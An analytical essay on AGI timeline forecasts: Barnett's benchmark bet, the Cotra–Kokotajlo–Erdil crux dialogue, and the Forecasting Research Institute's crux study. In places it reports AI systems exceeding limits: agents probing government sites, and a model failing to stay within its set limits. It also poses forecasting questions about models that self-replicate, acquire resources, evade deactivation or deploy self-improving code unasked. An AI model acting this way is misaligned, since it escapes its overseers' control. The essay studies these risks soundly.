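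The threshold of two milestones out of seven also made the bet less attractive to sceptics. If a sceptic with long timelines gives each milestone only a 25% chance and the seven are independent, the chance that two or more occur is about 56%, so the sceptic should refuse to offer even odds. The milestones were not independent, because several depended on general progress in language models. If either all seven or none occurred, the chance would be 25%. The actual chance was somewhere between these figures, but a sceptic had to be confident that nearly every milestone would be missed for the bet to be attractive.

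MATH is the clearest example of a misleading milestone. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the problems, and the researchers who compiled them had called them difficult. After Minerva's result, he downloaded the problems and found that many only required substituting numbers into a formula, and some were simple enough for Wolfram Alpha, a website that does calculations, to solve. He also noticed that the earlier record of 6.9% belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old. Much of the jump from 6.9% to 50%, which had looked like a sudden advance in machine reasoning, happened because nobody had previously tried a large model on easy questions.

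Barnett concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, not that language models were better at mathematics, and he moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier. A commenter who was betting against him argued that if existing models could already do this and nobody had known, Barnett had been underestimating them and should shorten his timelines substantially. The commenter offered a second bet with something else in place of MATH. Barnett declined, saying that he knew of no other good dataset and had been careless enough the first time. Both had a point. Barnett said he had already believed that models could do routine problems, so he learned little about models from finding such problems in the test. But some of the harder problems that Minerva solved surprised him, and he did count those.

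In the retrospective he wrote shortly before conceding, Barnett treated nearly the whole list the same way. This could become an excuse, because a forecaster who calls every test easy once a machine has passed it can never be wrong. His strongest examples avoid this problem, because anyone could have read the MATH problems in April 2022 or worked out that guessing among four answers earns 25%, and DeepMind had already described the flaw in the APPS tests. His claim that scoring 80% on MMLU would not even show high competence in a subject is more doubtful. A commenter replied that ordinary people averaged about 35% and GPT-3 about 45%.

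### Did the lost bet confirm short timelines?

One reader argued that the offer had tested the claim that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, since people would have dismissed that claim if no more than one milestone had arrived by 2026. Barnett had conceded after less than a year, so the reader thought he should clearly accept the claim and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029.

Barnett disagreed, explaining that people used the word AGI for very different things. His median for AI that scored very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years, while his median for AI that radically transformed the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war and other setbacks to delay the second until long after the first. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he had defined his date for transformative AI as the first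 year in which world output grows by more than 30% or an event of similar importance occurs.

In that essay he also listed his reasons for changing his mind, and none was among the bet's seven milestones. He had come to think that language models could manage long chains of reasoning, partly from using ChatGPT, which he said made him realize he had been ignorant of what GPT-3 could do. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037. He now took more seriously the possibility that AI would speed up AI research and that companies would spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training, and he expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years instead of twenty.

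The reader's argument fails because of the likelihood ratio. The table shows the calculation, using invented probabilities and an onlooker who initially gives short timelines a 30% chance.

| How hard the milestones are | Chance of two or more if timelines are short | Chance if timelines are long | Likelihood ratio if they arrive | Onlooker's belief in short timelines if they arrive | Belief if they do not |
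|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As hard as Barnett first believed | 80% | 40% | 2 | 46% | 12.5% |
| As easy as he later judged them | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% | 18% |

Barnett and Besiroglu lose the same $500 in both rows. In the first row, the loss gives an onlooker one bit of evidence for short timelines, and the onlooker still thinks them slightly less likely than not. In the second, it gives 0.08 bits, and the onlooker's view hardly changes. The terms of the bet reflected what Barnett believed about the milestones when he made it, which depended on how well he knew the tests. An onlooker who wants to know about AGI has to ask how likely the milestones were on each view of AGI, and both views made them very likely once somebody had read the problems and extended the trends.

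The second row still slightly favours short timelines, so the reader had the direction right but was badly wrong about the size. Barnett's loss was also relevant to his own timelines, since he named their length as one of its two causes.

Barnett chose benchmarks because he wanted a bet that would suit both people who expected a sudden takeoff and people who expected a gradual one. He called benchmarks "fairly neutral markers" because even someone who expected AI to have no economic effect before AGI would expect it to do well on tests first. But he too expected machines to pass such tests long before they transformed the economy. He pointed out that AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, and that researchers usually responded by creating harder ones.

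The robot and Tesla milestones, which the commenter counted as unmet, look more like a success for the sceptics. Barnett had said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while machines still could not drive well or wash dishes. The retracted post's author had answered this in 2022, writing that dangerous AI might combine extremely capable software engineering with an understanding of the physical world not much better than that of existing models. Of the seven milestones, the author thought only MMLU and APPS were likely in the world the post described, and the two mathematics milestones were the only other plausible ones. Robots' failure to unload a dishwasher is therefore no evidence against that forecast.

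## Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil compare forecasts, 2023

In November 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, brought together Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI for three hours of written argument. He wanted to find their cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. He asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

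They also drew their probability curves. Erdil's had a very long tail, with a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Cotra gave 25% to Kokotajlo's median world or a faster one, and 15% to Erdil's or a slower one.

Cotra remarked that a gap between 25% and 50% is hard to argue about because it amounts to one bit of evidence that one person has seen and the other has not. The gap is closer to 1.6 bits, since the odds go from 1:3 to 1:1, but she was right that it is hard to argue about. A person can pick up that much evidence from many small impressions over several years and be unable to say where it came from.

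### How each of them reached a date

Cotra and Kokotajlo used much the same model. Cotra had written a report estimating how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Tom Davidson had extended it to include AI systems speeding up AI research along the way. Kokotajlo had considered about half a dozen alternatives, including polls of AI scientists and forecasts inferred from stock prices, but trusted them less.

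They disagreed mainly about the amount of computing needed, which Kokotajlo put a few factors of ten lower. The original report gave much weight to the idea that an AI must practise long tasks to learn them, which takes a lot of computing. Kokotajlo thought that nearly all the training could consist of predicting the next moment, with a little practice on long tasks added. He guessed that 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each (about 12 days) would be enough to go with 100 trillion examples of prediction. By 2023 Cotra had largely come to agree, but she expected making the systems reliable to take more work. She had also been surprised by how few good products companies had built on language models.

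A modest disagreement about computing can produce a large difference in forecast dates. Companies were spending little on training compared with what they could afford, and Cotra expected a single run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. She gave a 25% chance that AI could do the remote jobs by then. After that, growth in training compute would slow because it would depend on building more chip factories and data centres. Kokotajlo thought AGI would more likely than not arrive before this slowdown.

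Erdil gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would look back and find that Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and fell back on the long timescales suited to a technology that is possible but that nobody has a plan for building. If Cotra's 15% for Erdil's world is her chance of waiting more than 40 years, then her forecast, at half weight, supplies about 42 of the 50 percentage points that Erdil gave to the first 40 years. The remaining 8 or so must come from the half in which the model fails, which implies that he gave AGI only about a 15% chance of arriving within 40 years in that case.

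Cotra and Erdil therefore differed mostly over whether something unforeseen would get in the way. Erdil said he could not name the obstacle, and that any specific one he could name was unlikely to be right. That is a reasonable basis for a wide forecast, but it provides no date for checking whether the obstacle has appeared.

They also disagreed about how to allow for delay. Erdil multiplied his time estimates, as he would for any project. Kokotajlo argued that projects overrun when people estimate them by imagining a series of steps, and that nobody would halve the slope of a well-established trend to correct for this. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, and had doubled the wait to get 2027. He might add a few more years, but he found adding 15 very implausible.

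### Learning an unfamiliar game

The most promising crux was whether AI could learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra thought people had exaggerated GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given some English sentences with French translations, GPT-3 would translate another, but it already knew both languages and had learned from the examples only that the task was translation. People generalise much further, and can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah.

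Cotra proposed a demonstration in which an AI trained to play unfamiliar platform games, adventures and visual novels is given its first shooting game and plays it decently after about an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards Cotra's forecast. Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux, because he expected AI to transform research without it.

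This was a crux for two of them, but a poor way to separate their forecasts. Erdil did not expect a large improvement in transfer within the next few years, and Cotra leaned slightly against seeing it even within a decade. She thought the first systems to automate AI research would resemble grizzly bears, which evolved to catch salmon and do little else. Both thought the demonstration unlikely, so another year without it would provide almost no evidence about which of them was right.

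The closest match to Cotra's demonstration came in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules players must work out, and people can solve all of them. When the benchmark was released in March, the best model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 62.7% on its standard set-up. By 2023 standards this is a large and surprising gain, though small puzzles are easier to practise for than a new genre of video game. When Kokotajlo suggested a similar milestone in the dialogue, Cotra answered that someone with Erdil's views should care a lot about how the model had trained.

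### Speeding research up and slowing it down

Kokotajlo thought GPT-4 was already good at programming. He did not believe it would take ten more years and a ten-thousandfold increase in training computation to get a system that could do a remote OpenAI engineer's job at ten times the speed. He guessed that such systems would let his own team work about ten times faster. Cotra replied that a ten-thousandfold increase was less than two GPT generations and sounded about right. She expected the first such systems to bring smaller gains while companies reorganized their work around them.

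Erdil expected AI to help engineers a lot within ten years without replacing them. He thought it might still lose track of long arguments, choose research directions badly or fail to debug complicated code. He compared doubling the speed of AI research to raising AI revenue from $100 billion a year to $10 trillion. Kokotajlo asked him to name a programming task that would shorten his timelines if an AI could do it by 2025. This was the dialogue's most direct request for an observation that would separate their views, but the conversation moved on before Erdil named a task.

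Habryka also asked whether they had allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay the field by no more than a year, though he hoped for several. Cotra expected regulation and public-relations worries to slow AI in the way they slow any important technology. Erdil thought such things could matter, but he had made a general allowance for factors he had missed, not a specific one for these. None of them gave a date for a slowdown. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI would resume training only once it had better safeguards. A pause of a few months would be compatible with all three views.

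### Erdil's median world

Erdil expected training runs to grow to between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in five to ten years, after which shortages would slow that growth. He thought AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in five years. In ten years, he thought, individual AI companies might take in about $30 billion a year, and the industry would look like today's technology industry, valuable but not transformative.

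The measurable predictions came true early. The Olympiad gold came in July 2025, after less than two years rather than the predicted five. The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026) that OpenAI already had a higher revenue run rate than Erdil had suggested for 2033. But the broader description still fits, because AI companies are very valuable while the world economy is growing far below a transformative rate.

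These misses are evidence against Erdil's sense of pace, but it is hard to say how much they favour Cotra or Kokotajlo, because neither gave probabilities for gold or for revenue in the dialogue. Cotra called Erdil's world plausible. Kokotajlo objected mainly to what came after it, asking why solving the remaining problems should take 30 more years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that 2065 was only his median and that he was giving the betting odds he would intuitively accept.

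### A scenario in six stages

Kokotajlo then wrote a short scenario ending in superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026, and asked how much each stage would raise everyone's probability of AGI by 2027.

| What has happened, and when in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A model better than GPT-4 can operate a computer (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
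| 2. Its developer tunes it into a popular general assistant (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A larger model plays some new games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers reportedly get twice as much done (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does basically all the work of AI research at its developer (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

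The first four stages would have moved all three forecasters by similar amounts, raising Kokotajlo's odds ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's nearly sevenfold. But their forecasts would not have converged, and Kokotajlo's odds would have gone from about 16 times Erdil's to 21 times. Two people can agree that an event is good evidence for AGI and both update on it without reducing their disagreement.

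Erdil's large move at stage 5 depended on how he read the phrase "basically doing all the work by itself." He took it to mean that AI was running the whole laboratory, which he could hardly imagine without AGI. Cotra had pictured AI staff with human managers. Erdil said that on her reading he might move only slightly from 30%, or not at all. He had also warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to determine later whether they had happened.

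The figures set an upper limit on how likely each forecaster thought the scenario was. Erdil gave AGI by 2027 a 6% chance overall and 30% if the first four stages occurred. He cannot have given those four stages more than a 20% chance, because 30% of anything larger would exceed 6%. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 27% for Cotra and 56% for Kokotajlo. All three may have thought the scenario far less likely than these limits. Kokotajlo explained afterwards that it was a thought experiment, not his median forecast.

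In a later comment under the dialogue, Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months late. If he and Erdil had both assigned probabilities at their upper limits, an on-time arrival would have given Kokotajlo an advantage of about 1.5 bits over Erdil. The actual advantage is smaller because the stage arrived late and Kokotajlo was relying on his own reading of a loose description. The dates for the last two stages have also passed, and superintelligence has not arrived.

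Kokotajlo and Erdil had more success over dinner in naming an observation that would separate their forecasts. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, had a list of machine-learning experiments that he could not run by himself. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to stand in for his engineers within four years. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought they probably would not within fifteen. If it happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position, and if it did not, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

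If Erdil gave the event just under a 50% chance in fifteen years, with the same chance each year, he gave it about 17% in four. Kokotajlo gave it at least 50%, so its occurrence would favour him by about three to one, or 1.6 bits. If it did not occur, the evidence would favour Erdil by about 0.7 bits. The test would provide much stronger evidence than the Olympiad bet could, and both men said in advance how they would respond to either result. However, the four years cannot end before November 2027, which is around the median date Kokotajlo gave for AGI in 2023. He therefore expected the test to end hardly any earlier than AGI arrived, while Erdil expected it to end decades earlier.

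### Do benchmark scores measure useful work?

By early 2025 AI was passing benchmarks faster than Cotra had expected. Around the time of the dialogue, she had begun funding tests of AI agents on realistic tasks that take experts from 15 minutes to a few hours. She had expected models to master these tasks during 2026, but they were on course to do so about a year early. She shortened her timelines substantially.

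She had also expected an assistant that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it, and had expected it before AI could do programming tasks of an hour or more. No such assistant had appeared. She told Kokotajlo that if both things had happened, her timelines would have matched his. The assistant's absence was some evidence for longer timelines, but how strong depended on whether superintelligence in 2027 would require useful assistants in 2024. Kokotajlo had never thought it would. In 2021 he had predicted useful assistants for the beginning of 2026, a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence in 2024 did not count against his forecast.

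Erdil drew a different lesson from the same period. In a recorded debate, dated 28 March 2025 in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, he and Barnett compared forecasts of when economic growth would first stay above 5% for a run of years. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil had shortened his forecast for remote jobs from 40 years to 30, and he said the most informative evidence had been AI companies' revenue, which he had expected to slow down. He thought progress in mathematics was close to irrelevant, since mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy and science has many other bottlenecks.

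People admire skill at chess or mathematics because it varies so much from person to person. Erdil takes that variation as a sign that evolution has done little to perfect the skill. Chess programs needed about a 100,000-fold gain in computing and software combined to go from the level of a moderate club player to that of a world champion. Planning an errand, or noticing that something has gone wrong and trying another way, looks trivial because almost everyone can do it. Erdil thinks evolution has worked on these abilities for much longer and that they will be harder for machines, though he admits that the rule has exceptions.

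His example was the AI model Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Its training data contained many guides to the game, and it could probably have told a stuck player what to do, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Barnett had seen Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, repeat the same steps without making progress on simple pages. In mathematics and competitive programming, models had gone in five years from worse than nearly all human programmers to among the best. Erdil saw improvement in everyday competence but no clear trend to extrapolate.

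Barnett applied the rule of conservation of expected evidence to Erdil's own history, asking why he did not move straight to a shorter forecast if every revision had gone in that direction. But Erdil could point to only two large revisions, the earlier one from a guess of about 200 years made before he had studied AI. Two revisions would go in the same direction half the time if each direction were equally likely, so he could reasonably reply that he had not updated often enough to suspect a bias.

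Revenue has since grown faster than he expected again. In March 2025 he expected OpenAI to take in about $12 billion that year, and he had come to think its forecast of $100 billion by 2029 was plausible. Steady growth between those figures would put 2026 revenue at about $20 billion, half the rate The Business Times reported in August. This should worry him more than any mathematics result, because he had chosen revenue as the more objective measure.

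Erdil also continued to forecast a long timeline while working to make AGI arrive sooner. Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu on his podcast as they were leaving Epoch to launch Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The interview opens with their case that AGI is another three decades away.

Erdil's disagreement with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is hard to test. Lifland's median for an automated coder was mid-2032, and Erdil's for automating all remote work is more than a decade later. A longer METR time horizon moves the AI Futures Project's forecast earlier. Erdil could predict the same horizon for next year and expect little to follow from it, because METR's tasks leave out much of what makes a worker useful. Kokotajlo had argued the opposite to him in early 2025, writing that if METR's trend continued, in about four years AI should be able to do a day's research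 or programming as well as a professional. METR's May 2026 time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours, at a 50% success rate. Kokotajlo had conceded that succeeding half the time on day-long tasks is different from doing a day's work as well as a person, and seemed worse.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programming activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. This is consistent with Erdil's account of bottlenecks, but also with Kokotajlo's view, since he expected AI companies to benefit from AI engineers long before the rest of the economy did. Distinguishing the two would require evidence from inside the AI companies, which is the hardest for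 outsiders to get.

### Five hinge questions

The 2025 LessWrong post *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* tried to turn this dispute into bets. It compares *AI 2027* with essays by Erdil and by Zhendong Zheng and Arjun Ramani. The five questions are which trend to extrapolate, whether AI can improve its own software faster than companies can install hardware, how suddenly computing turns into revenue, whether automating half of all tasks is enough for rapid growth, and how much regulation and safety worries will slow things down. According to the post, optimistic answers to three questions bring the median AGI date to between 2026 and 2029, and pessimistic answers to any two push it past 2040. These rules contradict each other when a reader is optimistic about three questions and pessimistic about the other two.

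The author proposed bets for each question. The table sets the main ones against the conditions for a separating observation.

| Bet | Clearly different probabilities? | Resolves well before AGI? | Would both sides accept the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue and AI companies' capital spending both double in a year, by late 2026 | Doubtful, since Erdil had raised his revenue forecasts | Yes, on most forecasts | Mostly |
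| Training a model takes a quarter of the time that an equally large run took 18 months earlier, by mid-2027 | Unclear | Not for *AI 2027* | No |
| Yearly revenue per Nvidia H100 chip passes $100,000, from about $10,000, by the end of 2027 | Probably | Not for *AI 2027* | Only after defining revenue per chip |
| A G7 country's output per person grows 6% a year for three years before general-purpose robots are common | Yes | No | Probably |
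| A leading AI company publicly delays a model for six months or more over safety, by January 2028 | Unclear | Not for *AI 2027* | Yes, but not what it means |

The spending bet is the most usable, but its result may be hard to interpret. Nvidia's sales have been growing fast enough for the short-timeline side to win, while the four largest cloud companies planned to raise their capital spending by only 77%. If the year ends that way, the sceptics will win even though the result will be much closer to the short-timeline forecast than to spending levelling off.

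A commenter pointed out that a company could cut training time by three-quarters just by using more chips at once, so the bet could be won without any of the software acceleration it was meant to detect.

The two sides do dispute whether AI suddenly becomes much more valuable once it is reliable, and revenue per chip addresses that question. Another commenter asked whether the $10,000 was an average over all AI chips, the revenue from one more chip, or a figure from one company, and the answer could easily decide the bet. Both sides would also claim a result of $40,000, because the author assigned a winner only above $100,000 or near $10,000. One reader suggested looking at a stock price instead. The cloud company CoreWeave owned about 250,000 Nvidia chips, and its valuation seemed to imply that chip prices would fall by 10 to 30% a year. Within two weeks the valuation had risen by half,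 which the author reasonably attributed to tariffs and other news.

The growth bet has no deadline, and no one can collect until growth has been rapid for three years. Erdil and Barnett used growth above 5% as a sign that the transformation had happened, so settling this bet mostly means waiting for the transformation. Yudkowsky's proposed bets on economic growth had the same problem.

Delays for safety are easy to observe but hard to interpret. The author counts them as drag, which favours long timelines. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters described a possible example. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. If the delay lasts until April, the long-timeline side wins the bet, even though the delay happened because OpenAI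 had built a model capable enough to worry it.

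## The Forecasting Research Institute's organised search for cruxes

Christiano, Barnett, Erdil and others looked for cruxes in comment threads, in a three-hour dialogue and over dinner. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to spend eight weeks looking for cruxes, with moderators and a scoring rule. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

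The study was about risk, not timelines. Its final question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. Two people can agree about when AGI will arrive but answer this question very differently.

The study still bears on timelines because its participants faced the same task as timeline forecasters. They disagreed widely about a distant outcome and had to find events, mostly due by 2030, that would change their forecasts. The scoring rule would work equally well if the final question were about the arrival of AGI. Speed was also a large part of the dispute.

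### Twenty-two people and 250 ideas

The institute had held a larger tournament in 2022, in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, generalists with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Critics said that the participants had barely engaged with each other, and that no one who could argue well for AI risk had taken part.

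For the 2023 study the institute recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. It first looked for concerned participants through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

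Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the most promising into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these and about an hour on each of four more. For every question, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the participant's forecast for the case in which the event did not happen, since the two forecasts, weighted by the likelihood of each case, must average to the present forecast.

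The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap between their forecasts.

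### How the study scored a question

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures, one of which is the value of information, or how much a forecaster expects to learn from a question. To calculate it, they compare the forecast after a yes, and the forecast after a no, with the present one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the formula for expected evidence. They then average the two results, weighted by the forecaster's own probability of each answer.

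Suppose a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and another event a 20% chance. They would lower the 25% to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The first change is worth 0.18 bits and the second 0.008, for a probability-weighted average of 0.04 (converted from the study's base-10 logarithms). Knowing for certain whether catastrophe would occur would be worth 0.81 bits to this person, so asking whether the event will happen is about 5% as informative. The best question for the median concerned participant was about as informative as this one.

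The value of discrimination is how much the answer to a yes-or-no question would be expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. Their disagreement is the evidence the final outcome would be expected to give for the first person's forecast if the first were right, plus the evidence it would give for the second's if the second were right. The score is their present disagreement minus the average of what it would be after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is. The two people usually disagree about how likely a yes is, so the researchers pooled their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

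The report's main example uses two participants under the pseudonyms Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned. They forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. Blake gave this a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, for a pooled estimate of 22.2%.

| | Blake's chance of catastrophe | Yael's chance of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement in bits |
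|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.64 |
| If METR reaches that conclusion | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.31 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 1.33 |

The average future disagreement is 0.222 × 2.31 + 0.778 × 1.33, or about 1.55 bits. This is 0.09 bits less than now, a reduction of roughly 5% (the published figure is 5.35%). In percentage points, the gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. The report gives 21.48, apparently by taking 5.35% off 22.7, but by either calculation the crux narrows the gap by about one point.

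Nearly all of that point comes from Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the METR finding is. Yael's forecast would be 11.1 points higher after a yes than after a no, and the pooled probability of a yes is 9.3 points below Yael's own. Multiplying the two gives one point. If they had both given the finding the same probability, learning the answer could not have brought their forecasts closer on average, because each person's expected future forecast equals their present one. Any narrowing after one answer would be offset by at least as much widening after the other. People who share all their near-term forecasts therefore cannot have a crux that is expected to narrow the gap between them.

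### What would move the two groups

The METR question was the best crux the study found. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, it was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Its answer would still not bring the two groups' forecasts together. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 25% chance and would lower their risk estimate from 25% to about 23% if it never came. The median sceptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1% if it did come, but gave it only a 1% chance. Something like this follows from conservation of expected evidence, since a person at 0.1% cannot consistently expect a more than 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

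The next table gives each group's median probability for some of the events. The last column shows the share of its disagreement that the median pair would expect to resolve by learning whether the event happened.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities above | 25% | 1% | 5.35% |
| AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it | 10% | 2% | 1.58% |
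| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.09% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | −0.03% |
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | −1.01% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | −1.64% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | −10.33% |

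The sceptics were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about AI programming, and twice as optimistic about mathematics, so their doubts about catastrophe did not rest on doubts about AI's near-term abilities in either field. Similarly, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term developments. The experts expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but the medals came in 2025.

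The groups did disagree about testing rules. If each group's median forecast represents its side, the result will provide between 1.7 and 2 bits of evidence on average, more than thirty times what Christiano and Yudkowsky could expect from their Olympiad bet. But the median participant in each group would not change their forecast of catastrophe in response. An onlooker would learn which group understood American politics better, but almost nothing about AI risk. Short- and long-timeline forecasters could make the same mistake by betting on something they disagree about for reasons unrelated to timelines.

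The question about economic growth was no more useful. Many participants did not think that growth of 4% a year would be surprising, or that they would learn much about AI from it. It was one of six questions that had no informational value for the median participant in either group.

The question about alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would drive the groups apart. In the median pair, the concerned Riley gave catastrophe a 30% chance and the sceptic Claire gave it one in a billion. Riley would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire would keep the same estimate either way, and thought the researchers very unlikely to change their minds. Each group's most informative question by 2030 was whether people like themselves, which for the sceptics meant superforecasters, would change their minds.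 Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change as a sign of persuasive new evidence and were not planning to follow the crowd.

### Nearer on the outcome than on the date

The gap shrank when the researchers took up a participant's suggestion to ask about longer periods. They grouped several bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being, and asked when the first would happen.

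| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group gave these outcomes a 40% chance over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave them 30%. The concerned group put most of its 40% in this century, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was therefore about how soon the harm would come.

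The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought the last few percent of tasks might take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars, and that AI would need advanced robots to control physical resources. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

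Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, though their median dates within the century could still be far apart. Its arrival alone would therefore do little to show which group was right. They disagreed mostly about the years after that, and no event before AGI can settle that disagreement directly.

The study's most direct question about transformative AI was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. The question's only flaw as a separating observation is its distant date, though that flaw is serious. It was also a poor crux for catastrophe, because participants disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Vincent, in the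 concerned group, thought that economically useful AI and world-ending AI would have much in common. Stella, in the same group, pointed out that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so a yes would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

### How much weight the results can bear

Eleven people per group is a very small sample. To see how much the rankings depended on chance, the researchers drew many new groups of eleven at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again. The growth question and the one about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group, but most of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

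The institute also chose participants who disagreed strongly and explained themselves well, partly to answer critics of the 2022 tournament. This makes sense in a search for cruxes, but it means that the medians do not describe AI researchers or superforecasters in general. The median pair also does not describe every pair. The forecast of Ume, a concerned participant, would have dropped from 60% to 3% if METR found the dangerous abilities, because Ume reasoned that only a well-aligned system would show them to its testers and do no harm.

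The most serious objection is that every score depends on people's guesses about how they would react to something that has not happened. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on whether anyone does this well, and their own data give reasons for doubt. They asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously.

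Errors of this kind could easily reorder the list of questions, but they are less likely to overturn the finding that no single question closes much of the gap. If Yael had underestimated their own reaction to the METR result by half, the crux would still have closed only about two points of the 23-point gap.

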